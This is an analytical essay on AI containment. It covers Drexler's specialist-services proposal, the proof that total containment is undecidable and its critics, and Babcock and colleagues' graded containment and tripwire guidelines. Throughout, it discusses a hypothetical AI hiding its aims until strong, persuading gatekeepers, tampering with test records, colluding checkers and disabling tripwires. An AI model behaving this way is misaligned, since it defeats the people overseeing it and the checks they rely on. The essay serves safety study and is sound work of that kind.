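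The first step is to have an AI rewrite an AI system to be as small as possible while keeping its ability to learn. The "MDL" in the title stands for minimum description length, which measures a system's size by its shortest description. Facts take up space, as do detailed plans about the outside world. The rewritten AI can learn well without either, so the process should remove most of them. Drexler compared the result to an infant, who is born without knowing a word but can learn any language.

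Developers then make several copies and teach each one a single subject, keeping a record of everything they show it. One copy might learn to prove theorems and another to design computers. After each task, developers can reset a copy to its original state so that it doesn't accumulate information about the world. Finally, they connect the copies into a system that can do what none could do alone.

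Drexler's idea of using specialists is relevant to Bostrom's objection that it is hard to stunt an AI enough to make it safe without making it useless. The specialists would be severely limited in what they know, but not in how well they reason about their own subject. The system as a whole could be useful because the specialists have different limits.

Bostrom had also worried that a superintelligence might deduce a great deal from very little information. Drexler replied that nobody can work out facts that depend on accidents of history by reasoning alone. A system that has never seen human language, for example, cannot guess whether its users speak Chinese or English. But he conceded that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer once it has seen samples of everyday knowledge about the world. Developers could therefore rely on this kind of stunting much more safely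 for a theorem prover than for a political adviser.

Drexler's main example, an engineering system, also suggests a different kind of box. One specialist component discusses the user's requirements and makes sketches. Another turns these into a formal description of the problem. Others generate designs, test them in simulation and store the best ones in a catalogue. The parts with superhuman engineering ability have no contact with the user, who deals only with a component that plays no role in the engineering.

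Bostrom's main reservation about boxing was that a brilliant AI might persuade the person reading its output. In Drexler's system, that person reads messages from a specialized component that needs little knowledge beyond the user's language and the vocabulary of one field. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because the component may still be very good at conversation. Dividing the system also gives developers more boundaries to watch. Ten components can form 45 pairs, and developers have to decide what, if anything, may pass between each pair. Bostrom's warning about overlooked channels applies to every pair.

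Drexler acknowledged that his plan had weaknesses, since people could combine safe components into a dangerous system, and there is no sharp boundary between the reasoning used to design a circuit and the reasoning used to plan a strategy. Bostrom similarly argues in chapter 10 that software meant to be a mere tool may find a solution its users never intended, or begin to plan as an agent would, if it searches powerfully enough. Drexler also assumed that AIs would learn to improve themselves before they became dangerous agents, or that developers could return to an earlier, harmless version. He thought distillation might still work on a system that was already hiding its aims, by replacing complicated structures that nobody understands with simpler ones.

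He left open which safeguards would fail independently and which would fail together. Suppose three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance of a shared flaw that defeats all three, that risk rises to about 5.1%, roughly fifty times as high. Specialists distilled from the same original AI could easily share a flaw, so having many of them does not in itself provide many independent checks.

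By 2019 this had become a general account of how AI might develop. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a mind with goals of its own, whereas most actual AI systems provide services. Because AI research is a collection of tasks, he argued, companies can automate more and more of it and make progress faster and faster without building a single system that rewrites itself. The result would be "comprehensive AI services", a large set of systems that could together do any task, including developing new services. In a slide talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he called the account "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", since it predicted where the technology was going and also recommended a safer way to build it.

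In 2015, Drexler proposed stunting an AI mainly by keeping knowledge from it. He later argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system can know a great deal about the world and still do a narrow task safely. A translation program, for example, may need broad knowledge to translate well, but that does not mean it will do anything except translate. Developers would then limit an AI's task and resources, and could often leave its knowledge unrestricted.

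Drexler also suggested using AIs to check one another. Several systems would compete to propose solutions, and others to find errors in those solutions. He thought developers could easily prevent these systems from colluding by giving them different abilities, information and roles, and no memory of their earlier dealings. A person judging the output of a boxed AI would then have help.

Drexler also proposed training an AI adviser by scoring its plans on what they would achieve if people accepted them, rather than on actual results. Suppose a plan would bring people a benefit of 10 and there is a 50% chance that they will accept it. An adviser scored on actual results has an expected score of 5, which it can double by persuading people to accept. Under Drexler's method it scores 10 however persuasive it is, so it gains nothing by manipulating anyone. This removes one motive for misleading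 a gatekeeper, provided that the developers can predict the results accurately. Drexler acknowledged that commercial competition might still favour systems whose messages people found appealing.

Drexler did not think a world of services would be safe, because the services could help malicious users or help people build dangerous agents. He wrote that his approach would reduce the problem of controlling AGI but not solve it. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by a reader who had discussed the idea with him several times, called it important but was sceptical about many of his conclusions. In 2023 Drexler wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but large language models had shown that one general technology could provide many different ones. He still thought developers could confine such models to particular tasks, but he thought people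 would probably build general agents too.

### Bostrom's treatment of many powers

Bostrom did consider using more than one AI. In chapter 10, he suggests that developers might build several question-answering AIs with slightly different programs and information, and show people an answer only if all the AIs agree. He presents this as a way to slightly reduce the risk of manipulation, whereas Drexler made competition between systems a central part of his plan.

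Bostrom also discusses social integration in chapter 9 as an incentive method, but he thinks it fails once an AI has a decisive strategic advantage and nobody is strong enough to punish it. He thinks that unless takeoff is slow, several AIs of similar strength might emerge only if people carefully coordinated their projects to keep any one from pulling ahead.

Bostrom and Hanson both think law can restrain a powerful agent when others are able to enforce it, but they disagree about whether those others will still be strong enough after takeoff. Hanson thinks they probably will be, because of his view of software, while Bostrom doubts it because of his view of self-improvement.

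In chapter 11, Bostrom examines what might happen if many powers did survive. He compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million in the early 1950s as cars and tractors replaced them. Unlike horses, people can own property, and in a fast-growing economy they could live comfortably on a small share of the world's capital. Hanson's hopes for human property owners are similar. But Bostrom points out that digital workers could copy themselves quickly, which might drive their wages down to the cost of running them. He also worries that competition could favour efficient minds that do not enjoy anything, or are not even conscious.

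He also thinks a balance of power might not last. A later advance might put one party ahead, or copies of the same AI might cooperate so well that they outcompeted everyone else. The powers might also agree to a treaty and create an authority strong enough to enforce it. Any of these could eventually leave a single power in charge, so people who had relied on rivalry among AIs to protect them might need another safeguard.

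The charge is therefore wrong about the book as a whole, but partly right about chapter 9. Bostrom mentions several AIs there only briefly, when discussing incentives, and judges boxing and stunting as if one team were applying each to one machine. He does not consider how much less each component would need to know or tell people if developers divided the work as Drexler proposed. The political scientist's objection also holds, because the chapter gives little guidance on choosing controls that rivals would adopt willingly.

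The claim that many AIs would be safer than one is harder to defend. If a hundred projects each had a box with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one would fail that year would be about 63%. In Hanson's scenario, that would usually be a local accident from which others could learn. If Bostrom is right about takeoff, the first failure could be a catastrophe that leaves no chance to learn from it.

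## The view that containment is impossible in principle

Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay contained. Developers would want that guarantee, because even a 1% chance that a box will fail is hard to accept if a single failure could cause a catastrophe. They posted *Superintelligence cannot be contained* online in July 2016, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version in January 2021. They dealt with chapter 9 more directly than most critics and repeated several of Bostrom's doubts about the methods it describes, but their main argument comes from the theory of computation and does not depend on the details of any of those methods.

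### The halting problem

The halting problem is to work out, from a computer program and its input, whether the program will ever finish. A program that counts from 1 to 10 finishes, while one that counts upwards in search of the largest whole number runs forever. Running a program may not give the answer, because one that is still going after a year could stop a minute later.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a predictor were right about every program. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. It would loop forever if predicted to stop, and stop if predicted to run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no predictor can be right about every program. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question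 undecidable if no method answers it correctly in every case.

People can still predict what many programs will do. Alfonseca and colleagues added a sentence to the journal version to make this clear, and changed their claim from saying that containment is impossible to saying that "total" containment is impossible.

### The proof

The paper describes a superintelligent machine as a computer with a program, *R*, that receives information about the state of the world, *D*, and acts according to the result. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise.

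The paper's definition of containment, unlike Bostrom's, requires a perfect judge of which actions to allow. A machine locked in a room with no network connection is boxed in Bostrom's sense, but it does not meet the paper's definition if the box also prevents harmless actions.

The judge would be a procedure called Harm, which takes *R* and *D* and answers whether running the program will harm humans. A second procedure, Control, would disable the program if the answer is yes and run it if the answer is no. The authors assume that the machine's programming language contains an explicit operation that harms humans and takes a finite time. This spares the judge the difficulty of deciding what counts as harm, yet they prove that it still cannot exist:

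1. Suppose Harm gives the right answer for every program and input.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world, and then performs the harmful operation.
3. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm goes on to harm people. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful operation.
4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm therefore also reveals whether *T* finishes.
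5. Since this works for every *T* and *I*, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" applies this to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program, including HaltHarm. Predicting the machine's behaviour in every case would then require being able to predict the behaviour of every program.

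### An example from Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. For example, 4 is 2 + 2, 6 is 3 + 3 and 8 is 3 + 5. Nobody has proved it, and nobody has found an exception among the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses Goldbach's conjecture to make the proof concrete. It describes a program that checks the even numbers in order, starting from 4, and does something harmful only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This is HaltHarm with the search for an exception in place of *T*. If the conjecture is true, the program searches forever and is safe, but otherwise it eventually does harm. Knowing for certain which it will do would therefore settle a famous open problem, even though the program is only a few lines long and its code is fully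 visible.

Watching the program would not help much, because observation can show that such a program is harmful but can never prove it safe. If the program checked a billion even numbers a second, it would need about 63 years to reach the end of the numbers people have already checked. Pérez-Acle ran a version for a million steps, and it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without finding an exception. After 1,001 steps, the same kind of test did expose a program based on the false claim that every square is below one million.

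Bostrom distrusted a clean record because an AI might hide its aims until it was strong, which he called the treacherous turn. The Goldbach program, which does harm only after an enormous search, has no aims to hide, but its clean record is just as uninformative. There is therefore reason to distrust a clean record even without the possibility of a treacherous turn, although such a program is a much less likely danger than an AI that hides its aims.

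The theorem shows only that no single method can deal with every program of this kind. The example does not by itself prove anything undecidable, since a proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe.

### Proofs about particular programs

After the journal version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* appeared, many news reports presented it as a proof that nobody can design a complex AI without unintended consequences. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They pointed out that the core of the argument, which goes back to a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns arbitrary programs. Developers need to know about the particular program they have written. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove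 or disprove every mathematical statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in their 2016 version. They acknowledged that engineers use formal verification, or mathematical proof that a program has certain properties, in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. But they argued that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence would have powerful sensors, take the whole state of the world as its input, and run on software written in a language that can express any computation. They thought this was unavoidable if people wanted the machine's help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

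The argument about languages is weak because engineers write simple, predictable programs in such languages every day, and CSER noted that researchers had formally verified an operating system. The paper also quoted Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, able to carry out any program. CSER replied that people still have reasons for choosing what to work out, and that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

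The point about inputs is harder to answer. A proof that a train-scheduling program never puts two trains on the same track needs a fairly simple description of tracks and trains. A proof that an AI's advice on an epidemic will harm nobody would need a description of how people and diseases behave. This is a serious practical obstacle, but it would remain even if the halting problem had an easy solution.

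To show how quickly programs become difficult to analyse, the paper discusses "busy beavers", idealised machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. At the time, researchers had identified the busy beavers only for machines with fewer than five internal states. The best five-state machine they knew of ran for 47,176,870 steps, and they had been unable to analyse about 40 others. The paper treats it as reasonable to assume that judging a superintelligence would be harder. But an engineer can choose a design that is easy to analyse, while a search for busy beavers has to deal with even the most difficult machines. The journal version adds that researchers can in principle identify the busy beaver for any fixed number of states, but that the methods must become ever more complex as the number grows.

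In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy granted that safety researchers were right in theory to distinguish designed programs from arbitrary ones, but doubted that the distinction would help in practice. He estimated from attendance at a large machine learning conference that about 1% of AI researchers worked on safety. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as their colleagues, he argued, there would be only about a 9% chance that the first general AI would be designed with safety in mind. Otherwise, people would face something like an arbitrary program.

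The estimate relies on workshop attendance as a measure of who will build general AI. Yampolskiy also uses "arbitrary" in a looser sense than it has in the theorem. An AI built by careless people is still one particular program, and somebody may be able to prove things about it. He is right, though, that a proof is much less likely if nobody designed the system to allow one.

### Refusing whatever nobody can certify

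A gatekeeper could run only the programs it can prove safe. It would refuse the Goldbach program without knowing whether the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is true, the gatekeeper has refused a safe program, but no harm results. Such a gatekeeper does not contain machines in the paper's sense, because it sometimes blocks harmless actions, but developers might be satisfied with it.

Pérez-Acle argues that a gatekeeper needs a list it can check, containing everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, but does not need a verdict on everything else. Some gatekeepers already work this way. He gives the example of a verifier that admits additions to the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe.

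However capable a gatekeeper is, if its proofs are always correct, there will be some safe programs it cannot certify. For example, a program could search for the gatekeeper's proof that the program itself is safe, and do harm if it finds one. No such proof can exist, because the program would find it and do harm, making the proof false. The program therefore searches forever and harms nobody, but the gatekeeper can never certify it.

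Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule on very small machines to measure how many safe ones it would reject. The rule admitted a machine only if it contained no forbidden operation. It admitted no harmful machines, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% for machines with three states to 47.3% for those with five. More sophisticated methods classified 98.2% of 483,641 short programs, all correctly, and left the rest undecided.

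He also generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. Running each for 128 steps was enough to catch every program known to be unsafe, so the hard cases are rare among small random programs. But he stresses that they are certain to arise when somebody writes a program with a particular gatekeeper in mind. A superintelligence would be neither small nor random, and Bostrom is mainly concerned with an AI that understands the people checking it.

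The journal version adds that, even with approximate solutions, people would at best have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This error rate does not distinguish between letting a harmful machine through and stopping a safe one. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 programs are harmful. A checker that misjudges 1% of programs at random makes about ten mistakes and has roughly a 10% chance of letting at least one harmful program through. A checker that rejects every program it cannot prove safe might reject 300 safe ones, an error rate of 30%, but it lets no harmful ones through if its proofs rest on a correct description of harm.

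In *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, Rahwan said the difficulty "makes the containment algorithm unusable". That is true of an algorithm that must eventually give the right answer about every program, but a gatekeeper that is still searching for a proof can leave the machine switched off.

### Time limits and finite computers

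The halting problem concerns programs that may run for an unlimited time, but to find out whether a program will do harm in its first million steps, developers can always run it for that many steps in isolation. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. Checking a system that will work for a year could therefore take about a year, and the developers would also need to know what inputs it would receive during that year.

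Real computers also have limited memory, so in principle somebody could check every state a computer can reach. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that this would take a much bigger computer, which would itself need checking by an even bigger one. Even a computer with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, and checking a billion of them a second would take about 40 trillion years.

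Melo and colleagues nevertheless think that developers can build AIs with proven properties. They propose starting with simple parts proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. They also want every AI to stop after a limited number of steps. A neural network that passes its input through a fixed series of layers always finishes, but an agent that repeatedly calls such a network may not. Limiting the number of calls ensures that the agent stops, but also prevents it from working on very long tasks. They stress that a system that always stops can be checked in principle, but is not necessarily safe.

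### Boxes that do not predict behaviour

Physical containment does not depend on predicting what a program will do. If the Goldbach program can do harm only through a network connection, it is harmless on a computer without one, whether or not the conjecture is true.

The proof relies on this kind of isolation, since HaltHarm can run *T* without hurting anyone only if *T* is cut off from the outside world. The journal version goes further and assumes that people have contained a superintelligence perfectly, so that experts can test it and decide whether to let it out. The question is then whether the experts could verify that it was harmless. The theorem is therefore a better argument against releasing an AI than against boxing one. The paper also quotes Yampolskiy's earlier conclusion that an AI should never leave its box, which makes sense only if the box can contain it.

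However, a useful box must let some output through, and a harmful answer may look harmless. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that tests each output and replaces any that fails with a safe dummy. Because the filter runs after the output exists, it doesn't have to predict what the AI will produce. It works with any AI that is certain to finish running, and they say the main practical difficulty is writing the rule the filter applies. It is easy to check that a number lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write a rule that recognises all advice that would eventually hurt someone.

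Bostrom's worry about gatekeepers is a human version of this difficulty. The theorem does not undermine his case, but it adds little support.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. The paper claims that having one AGI supervise another does not solve the problem, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needed auditing. It treats boxing and similar methods as permanent compromises, each of which gives up generality, quick verification or an exact guarantee. A developer could accept this and still use a box, since Bostrom never claimed that boxing had no drawbacks.

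### Whether containment is the kind of trait the theorem covers

Alfonseca and colleagues also claimed that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived. They relied on Rice's theorem, which they took to mean that no general method can detect any property that some programs have and others lack. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objected that the theorem covers only what a program computes, not how it computes it. For example, some machines have five internal states and others don't, but anyone can check by counting them.

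Fox thought that intelligence depends partly on how a machine works. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, even if its answers were the same. If speed is part of what intelligence means, Rice's theorem does not settle whether people can detect intelligence.

Fox made a similar argument about containment, which he defined as not leaking dangerous information. Two machines might always give the same answers, but one might briefly write a secret in its memory, where an observer could read it. Only the other would be contained, so containment would depend on more than a machine's answers.

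This criticism is weaker against the main proof, which uses the halting problem directly. If running a second program leaks nothing, a program that reveals a secret only after the second one finishes would be contained, in Fox's sense, only if the second one never finished. Fox still expected containment to be undecidable. He cited Yudkowsky's role-plays, which show that people can be persuaded but don't establish whether a general method of checking exists.

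### Living with unverified software

Alfonseca and colleagues conceded in both versions of their paper that people already live without the guarantee their proof ruled out. Billions of programs run on connected machines, and nobody can prove that opening an application on a phone will not set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war. People still use their phones every day, confident for all practical purposes that this will not happen.

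The authors did not think it obvious that people could be as confident about a superintelligence as they are about their phones, and admitted that computability theory could not answer the question. They added that modern machine learning makes a system's eventual behaviour even harder to anticipate. People trust their phones because they have long experience with software that does not plan around its users. If Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, similar experience with an AI would be much less reassuring.

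## The view that containment is useful engineering

Developers can test a particular program in a place where it can't do much damage, even though nobody can prove that every program is harmless. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) sets out what such a place would need if the program were an AGI, a system comparable to humans at most cognitive tasks. It expands on *The AGI Containment Problem*, which the three published at a conference on AGI in New York in July 2016. Babcock had given a talk on that earlier paper in June 2016 at MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*.

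The *Guidelines* is about containment in general, not chapter 9. It relies on *Superintelligence* for much of its account of what an AI might want and be able to do, but it responds directly to only one of the chapter's methods, tripwires.

They agreed with Bostrom that containment is not a long-term solution, and quoted without disputing it the writer Vernor Vinge's view that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. They wanted a container for developing AIs with more lasting safety properties, such as corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction) and value learning (in which an AI learns what people value and promotes it). They thought an AI with both properties would not need a container. But experience with software suggested to them that developers were very unlikely to get these properties right on the first try and would need a safe place to run flawed versions.

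### Why the tests need protection

The case for a container starts from the difficulty of testing an AGI. Developers would test it to find out whether it was safe, but testing a system at least as intelligent as a human may itself be dangerous, so they would need some assurance of its safety first. The system might also have a reason to interfere with the test, either to reach the outside world or to change the results.

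A good container would break this circle by letting developers test an AI before they know what it wants or how capable it is. The six requirements in the 2016 paper are meant to keep those tests safe for everyone outside the container and to make the results reliable.

Bostrom's discussion of boxing mostly concerns keeping an AI confined. Babcock and colleagues also wanted to keep it away from the evidence, so they did not think disconnecting the computer from the internet was enough. Disconnection does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems, or the hardware that the developers will use for the next test.

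A container can make an AI's test results authentic, but it does not solve the problem of the treacherous turn. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 tests and fails 30. If it can alter the records, its developers may read that it passed them all. Protecting the records lets them learn about the 30 failures, but they still won't know whether the AI passed the other 970 only to gain their trust.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on AI safety, had already addressed this difficulty in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which it compiled in 2015. The survey says that developers who do not trust an AI's goals need enough insight into its thinking to catch the moment when it first considers deceiving them. It suggests that being able to inspect an AI may therefore matter even more than containing it. It also warns that using a mature superintelligence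 could be very hazardous even in a well-designed container, because the AI would already have had a chance to make itself look harmless.

The survey also reports an argument that the control problem changes fundamentally when AI passes the human level, so a safety method that works on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones. Researchers who accept this should first argue convincingly that a method will keep working, and only then test it. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to reach safety mainly by testing. Babcock and his co-authors partly acknowledged it when they noted that an AI might become capable of new and undesirable plans as it surpassed people. They could still reply that a container lets developers discard the designs that fail early, which is valuable but does not show that the remaining designs are safe.

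Nobody can test a container against a superintelligence in advance. Babcock and his co-authors cited a saying in computer security, known as Schneier's law, that anyone can invent a security system that they cannot break. They therefore proposed letting many independent experts examine the design over a long period. They could accept a container that needed a few simple repairs, but not one that repairs could never make secure.

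This is also why Babcock and his co-authors wanted to begin decades before anyone might need the container. Hanson thought it was safe to wait until the systems existed before studying how to control them. Babcock and his co-authors thought that would be too late, because secure systems take years of review and a dangerous AI that escaped might leave no chance to correct the mistake. Some improvements might also require changes to the next generation of software. They added that experts can be badly wrong about dates, as the physicist Ernest Rutherford was when he dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933.

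### The parts of the problem

Babcock and colleagues divided the work into seven subproblems:

- threat modelling, or estimating what an AI might want and be able to do
- the trade-off between security and usability
- concrete mechanisms, the software and hardware that isolate the AI
- sensitive information, including what the AI should not be allowed to learn
- human factors, which include training and protecting the staff
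- tripwires
- graceful degradation, or making sure that one broken part does not open the whole container.

They considered the seven together because a decision about one can affect another. For instance, a tripwire might need to withhold some details of what set it off, because staff would read its report and the AI might have influenced it.

Their threat model avoids one of Davis's main complaints about *Superintelligence*, that it treats intelligence as a single quantity. They describe an AI's abilities separately, using Bostrom's own list of six, which includes strategic planning, persuasion and technological research. They point out that a chess computer can beat anyone at chess and be useless at everything else. An AI that is brilliant at engineering but bad at persuasion needs different protections from one with the opposite strengths.

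Babcock and his co-authors assume that an AI will probably want to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goal. They argue that even if this assumption is wrong, it gives a useful upper bound on how difficult the problem could be. Engineers often design for a heavier load than they expect, and by the same reasoning, Babcock and his co-authors do not need to settle the dispute between Bostrom and his critics about what an AI would be like. The drawback is that developers may build protection they do not need.

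Restricting what an AI knows is harder to reconcile with the plans of Babcock and his co-authors, who wanted to use containment partly for value learning. They thought such restrictions were more practical than keeping secrets in an ordinary computer system, because developers control everything a contained AI learns from. But an AI can learn what people value only from information about people, and the same information might help it manipulate them. Babcock and his co-authors hoped that some selection of data would be enough for value learning but not for manipulation. They doubted that limiting information would be sufficient, however, and concluded that developers would need stronger protections of other kinds.

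Babcock and his co-authors also left open how much an AI could infer from limited data, and found the existing theory inadequate for answering practical questions about it. Yudkowsky had speculated that a superintelligence would need very little data to work out how the world operates. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, had argued that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation.

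Only a few people would need to deal with a contained AI directly, fewer than most security specialists have to worry about, so a project could screen and train them carefully. But they would work under great stress and might face extremely clever attempts at persuasion. The Future of Life Institute's survey suggests learning from the controls on nuclear weapons. For example, a project might require two people to authorise critical decisions, or stage false alarms to see how its operators behave under pressure.

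Babcock and his co-authors claimed more progress on Bostrom's worry about gatekeepers than their evidence supports. They wrote that Yampolskiy had proposed ways of limiting communication so that even a superintelligent AI could not trick an operator into doing something dangerous. Such limits reduce the opportunity for persuasion, but nobody had tested them against an exceptional persuader. Babcock and his co-authors themselves called for research into how much an AI could safely communicate.

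### Light, medium and heavy containment

Earlier research on containment, including Yampolskiy's own, had generally assumed that the AI was superintelligent, so a container had to withstand anything that seemed theoretically possible. Measures that met this standard were very expensive. Babcock and colleagues thought this focus was a sensible priority but incomplete, because it offered nothing to developers of weaker systems and because a project with competitors was unlikely to adopt measures that would make it fall behind.

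They therefore ranked containment by what developers would be willing to pay for it.

| Grade | Likely users | Cost they would accept | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Groups that do not expect to build AGI soon | Very little money or inconvenience | Firewalls and ordinary software for isolating programs |
| Medium | Groups that know they may have a human-level system | Modest, keeping total costs within the same order of magnitude | Specialised hardware, or outside supervision that the project tests with drills |
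| Heavy | Groups that need strong theoretical assurance against a superintelligence | Very high, including a large loss of usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, or a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

Light containment is for researchers who see little need for containment because they expect their project to fall well short of AGI. They won't tolerate much inconvenience, but their project might succeed unexpectedly. The container only has to hold the system until they notice the breakthrough. It might also prevent accidents with less capable AIs, though Babcock and his co-authors did not expect it to hold a superintelligence.

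Heavy containment has a different purpose and much greater drawbacks. If an AI can give only ten yes-or-no answers, for example, it can send at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different messages. This leaves very little room to make a persuasive argument, but also to design a new medicine. A project would have reason to accept such limits only if its developers could tolerate rivals getting ahead and believed that weaker limits would be unsafe.

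Medium containment is the grade that would have to work during a race. Babcock and his co-authors thought responsible researchers had a good chance of adopting measures that kept their costs within the same order of magnitude. That may be too optimistic. Suppose the leading project has 24 months of work left and its nearest rival has 30. A container that adds 25% to the leader's remaining time uses up its whole lead. One that doubles the remaining time still meets the order-of-magnitude standard, but the rival finishes 18 months before the leader.

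The grades of containment answer the complaint that containment research dealt only with an all-powerful AI. If Davis is right that an AI's abilities will be limited, even light or medium containment may protect people effectively, with burdens that developers will accept. The grades also weaken Grace's argument that controls only delay an AI, because a team that loses less time to containment stays ahead of its rivals for longer. But the plan does not restrain a rival that uses no containment.

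A more basic problem is that a group chooses its grade of containment by what it believes about its system, so the grade may be too low if the system is more capable than the group thinks. Babcock and his co-authors wanted light containers to include some of the layers of medium ones, and medium containers some of the layers of heavy ones. A team could then presumably strengthen its container without replacing it, and would have time to do so as it learned more if takeoff lasted years. But if takeoff lasts days, as Bostrom thinks possible, a group that chose light containment because it did not expect AGI may not have time to strengthen it.

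### Making a container that researchers would use

A container that is secure in theory can fail because people dislike using it. Babcock and colleagues worried that a researcher might work within its limits for a while, then disable something essential to get past one of them. They also counted incompatibility with researchers' usual tools as a drawback, so a method that barely slowed the computer would still count as medium containment until somebody made it compatible with those tools.

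The Future of Life Institute's survey had listed "uptake" as one of the attributes a container should have, along with containment itself, robustness against accidental mistakes, and inspectability. Researchers should be able to run the same experiments inside the container as outside it, on different kinds of hardware and without losing much efficiency. The survey treats adoption by leading researchers in general AI as a key measure of success.

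It also suggests that a container could give researchers debugging tools they lack. Programs that run on many computers at once are hard to debug, so a container with unusually good tools for inspecting them might be attractive for reasons unrelated to safety. This answers competitive pressure better than an appeal to responsibility does, because a team might adopt such a container even if it did not believe in the danger. The same tools would help developers look for signs of deception.

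The survey and the two papers came from overlapping groups. Babcock and Kramár had contributed lists of research projects to the survey, which was partly a guide for grant applicants. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round. In the *Guidelines*, Yampolskiy thanked the institute and Elon Musk for part of his funding. The papers therefore develop the survey's ideas, and their agreement with it is not independent support.

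The survey covers several other methods from Bostrom's chapter. It proposes research on whether steep discounting of future rewards could help control an untrusted AI, which is the idea behind his reward tokens. It also suggests designing an AI and its container together if building a container for every possible AI proves too difficult. Such a container would fit its AI better but lose the wide applicability that Bostrom valued in physical containment.

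### The answer on tripwires

Bostrom doubted that a tripwire could contain a superintelligence, because the AI might find a way around it. Babcock and colleagues agreed that an AI with full control over its hardware might bypass or remove its tripwires. They proposed putting the tripwires inside a container whose internal barriers could keep the AI from disabling them or learning what they were.

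Bostrom lists containment and tripwires as separate methods, and in his account developers can add tripwires to other safeguards. The *Guidelines* treats them as dependent on each other, because containment keeps tripwires working and tripwires reveal when a barrier has failed. This answer works only as well as the barriers do, so it does not settle Bostrom's doubt about a superintelligence. It is more convincing for systems still in development, for which he thought tripwires were useful.

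Babcock and his co-authors divided tripwires into two kinds. A semantic tripwire reacts to the content of an AI's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. They compared it to an assertion, a line in a program that checks whether something the programmer expects to be true is true. A technical tripwire reacts to how the program runs, regardless of what the AI is thinking about. It might shut the AI down if the AI has modified itself, or if code is running where it should not be.

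Developers can write an assertion only if they know what the relevant part of the program means. In 2017, nobody knew what algorithms an AGI would use, so Babcock and his co-authors thought it was too early to design the content of semantic tripwires. They recommended working on technical tripwires first, and on ways to place either kind where an AI could not study it.

That order of work was reasonable, but it postponed the check that Bostrom's argument most requires. An AI preparing a treacherous turn would not need to modify itself or run code in a forbidden place, so a technical tripwire might have nothing to detect. Developers would have to read the AI's intentions to catch it, which is why the Future of Life Institute's survey emphasized inspectability.

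False alarms are a problem for both kinds. Suppose a tripwire goes off by mistake on 1% of days, and a real danger arises once in ten years. Over those ten years, staff would see about 37 false alarms and one real one, and they might well stop taking alarms seriously before the real one came. Babcock and his co-authors warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire for this reason, with disastrous results. Bostrom had made a similar point about managers who switch a system back on after an alarm. The survey adds that a tripwire that slows the AI down may never be adopted, and that organisations and governments need to decide beforehand how to respond to a serious alarm.

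### The objection that the parts do not fit together

In *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) reviewed the research on containment and objected that its mechanisms were developed in isolation from one another, a practice known as stovepiping. Each part of a stovepiped system may work, but the parts don't share information, and nobody is responsible for the gaps between them. They argued that a contained AGI would be complex and constantly changing, which would make the gaps worse, and that it might eventually leak through one of them. They cited both the 2016 paper and the *Guidelines* as work with this problem.

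The general warning is sound. If separate teams design a program's alarms and its shutdown procedure and never test the two together, they may discover during an emergency that an alarm on one computer does not stop the program on the others.

This criticism is unfair to the *Guidelines*, however, which includes a plan for connecting the parts. Babcock and colleagues wrote that they had avoided concentrating on one subproblem so as not to have blind spots. They proposed several layers of protection, each of a different type, with overlapping guarantees. An AI would have to get through the inner layers before it could reach the outer ones, and the alarms would ideally sit further out, where they would be harder to find.

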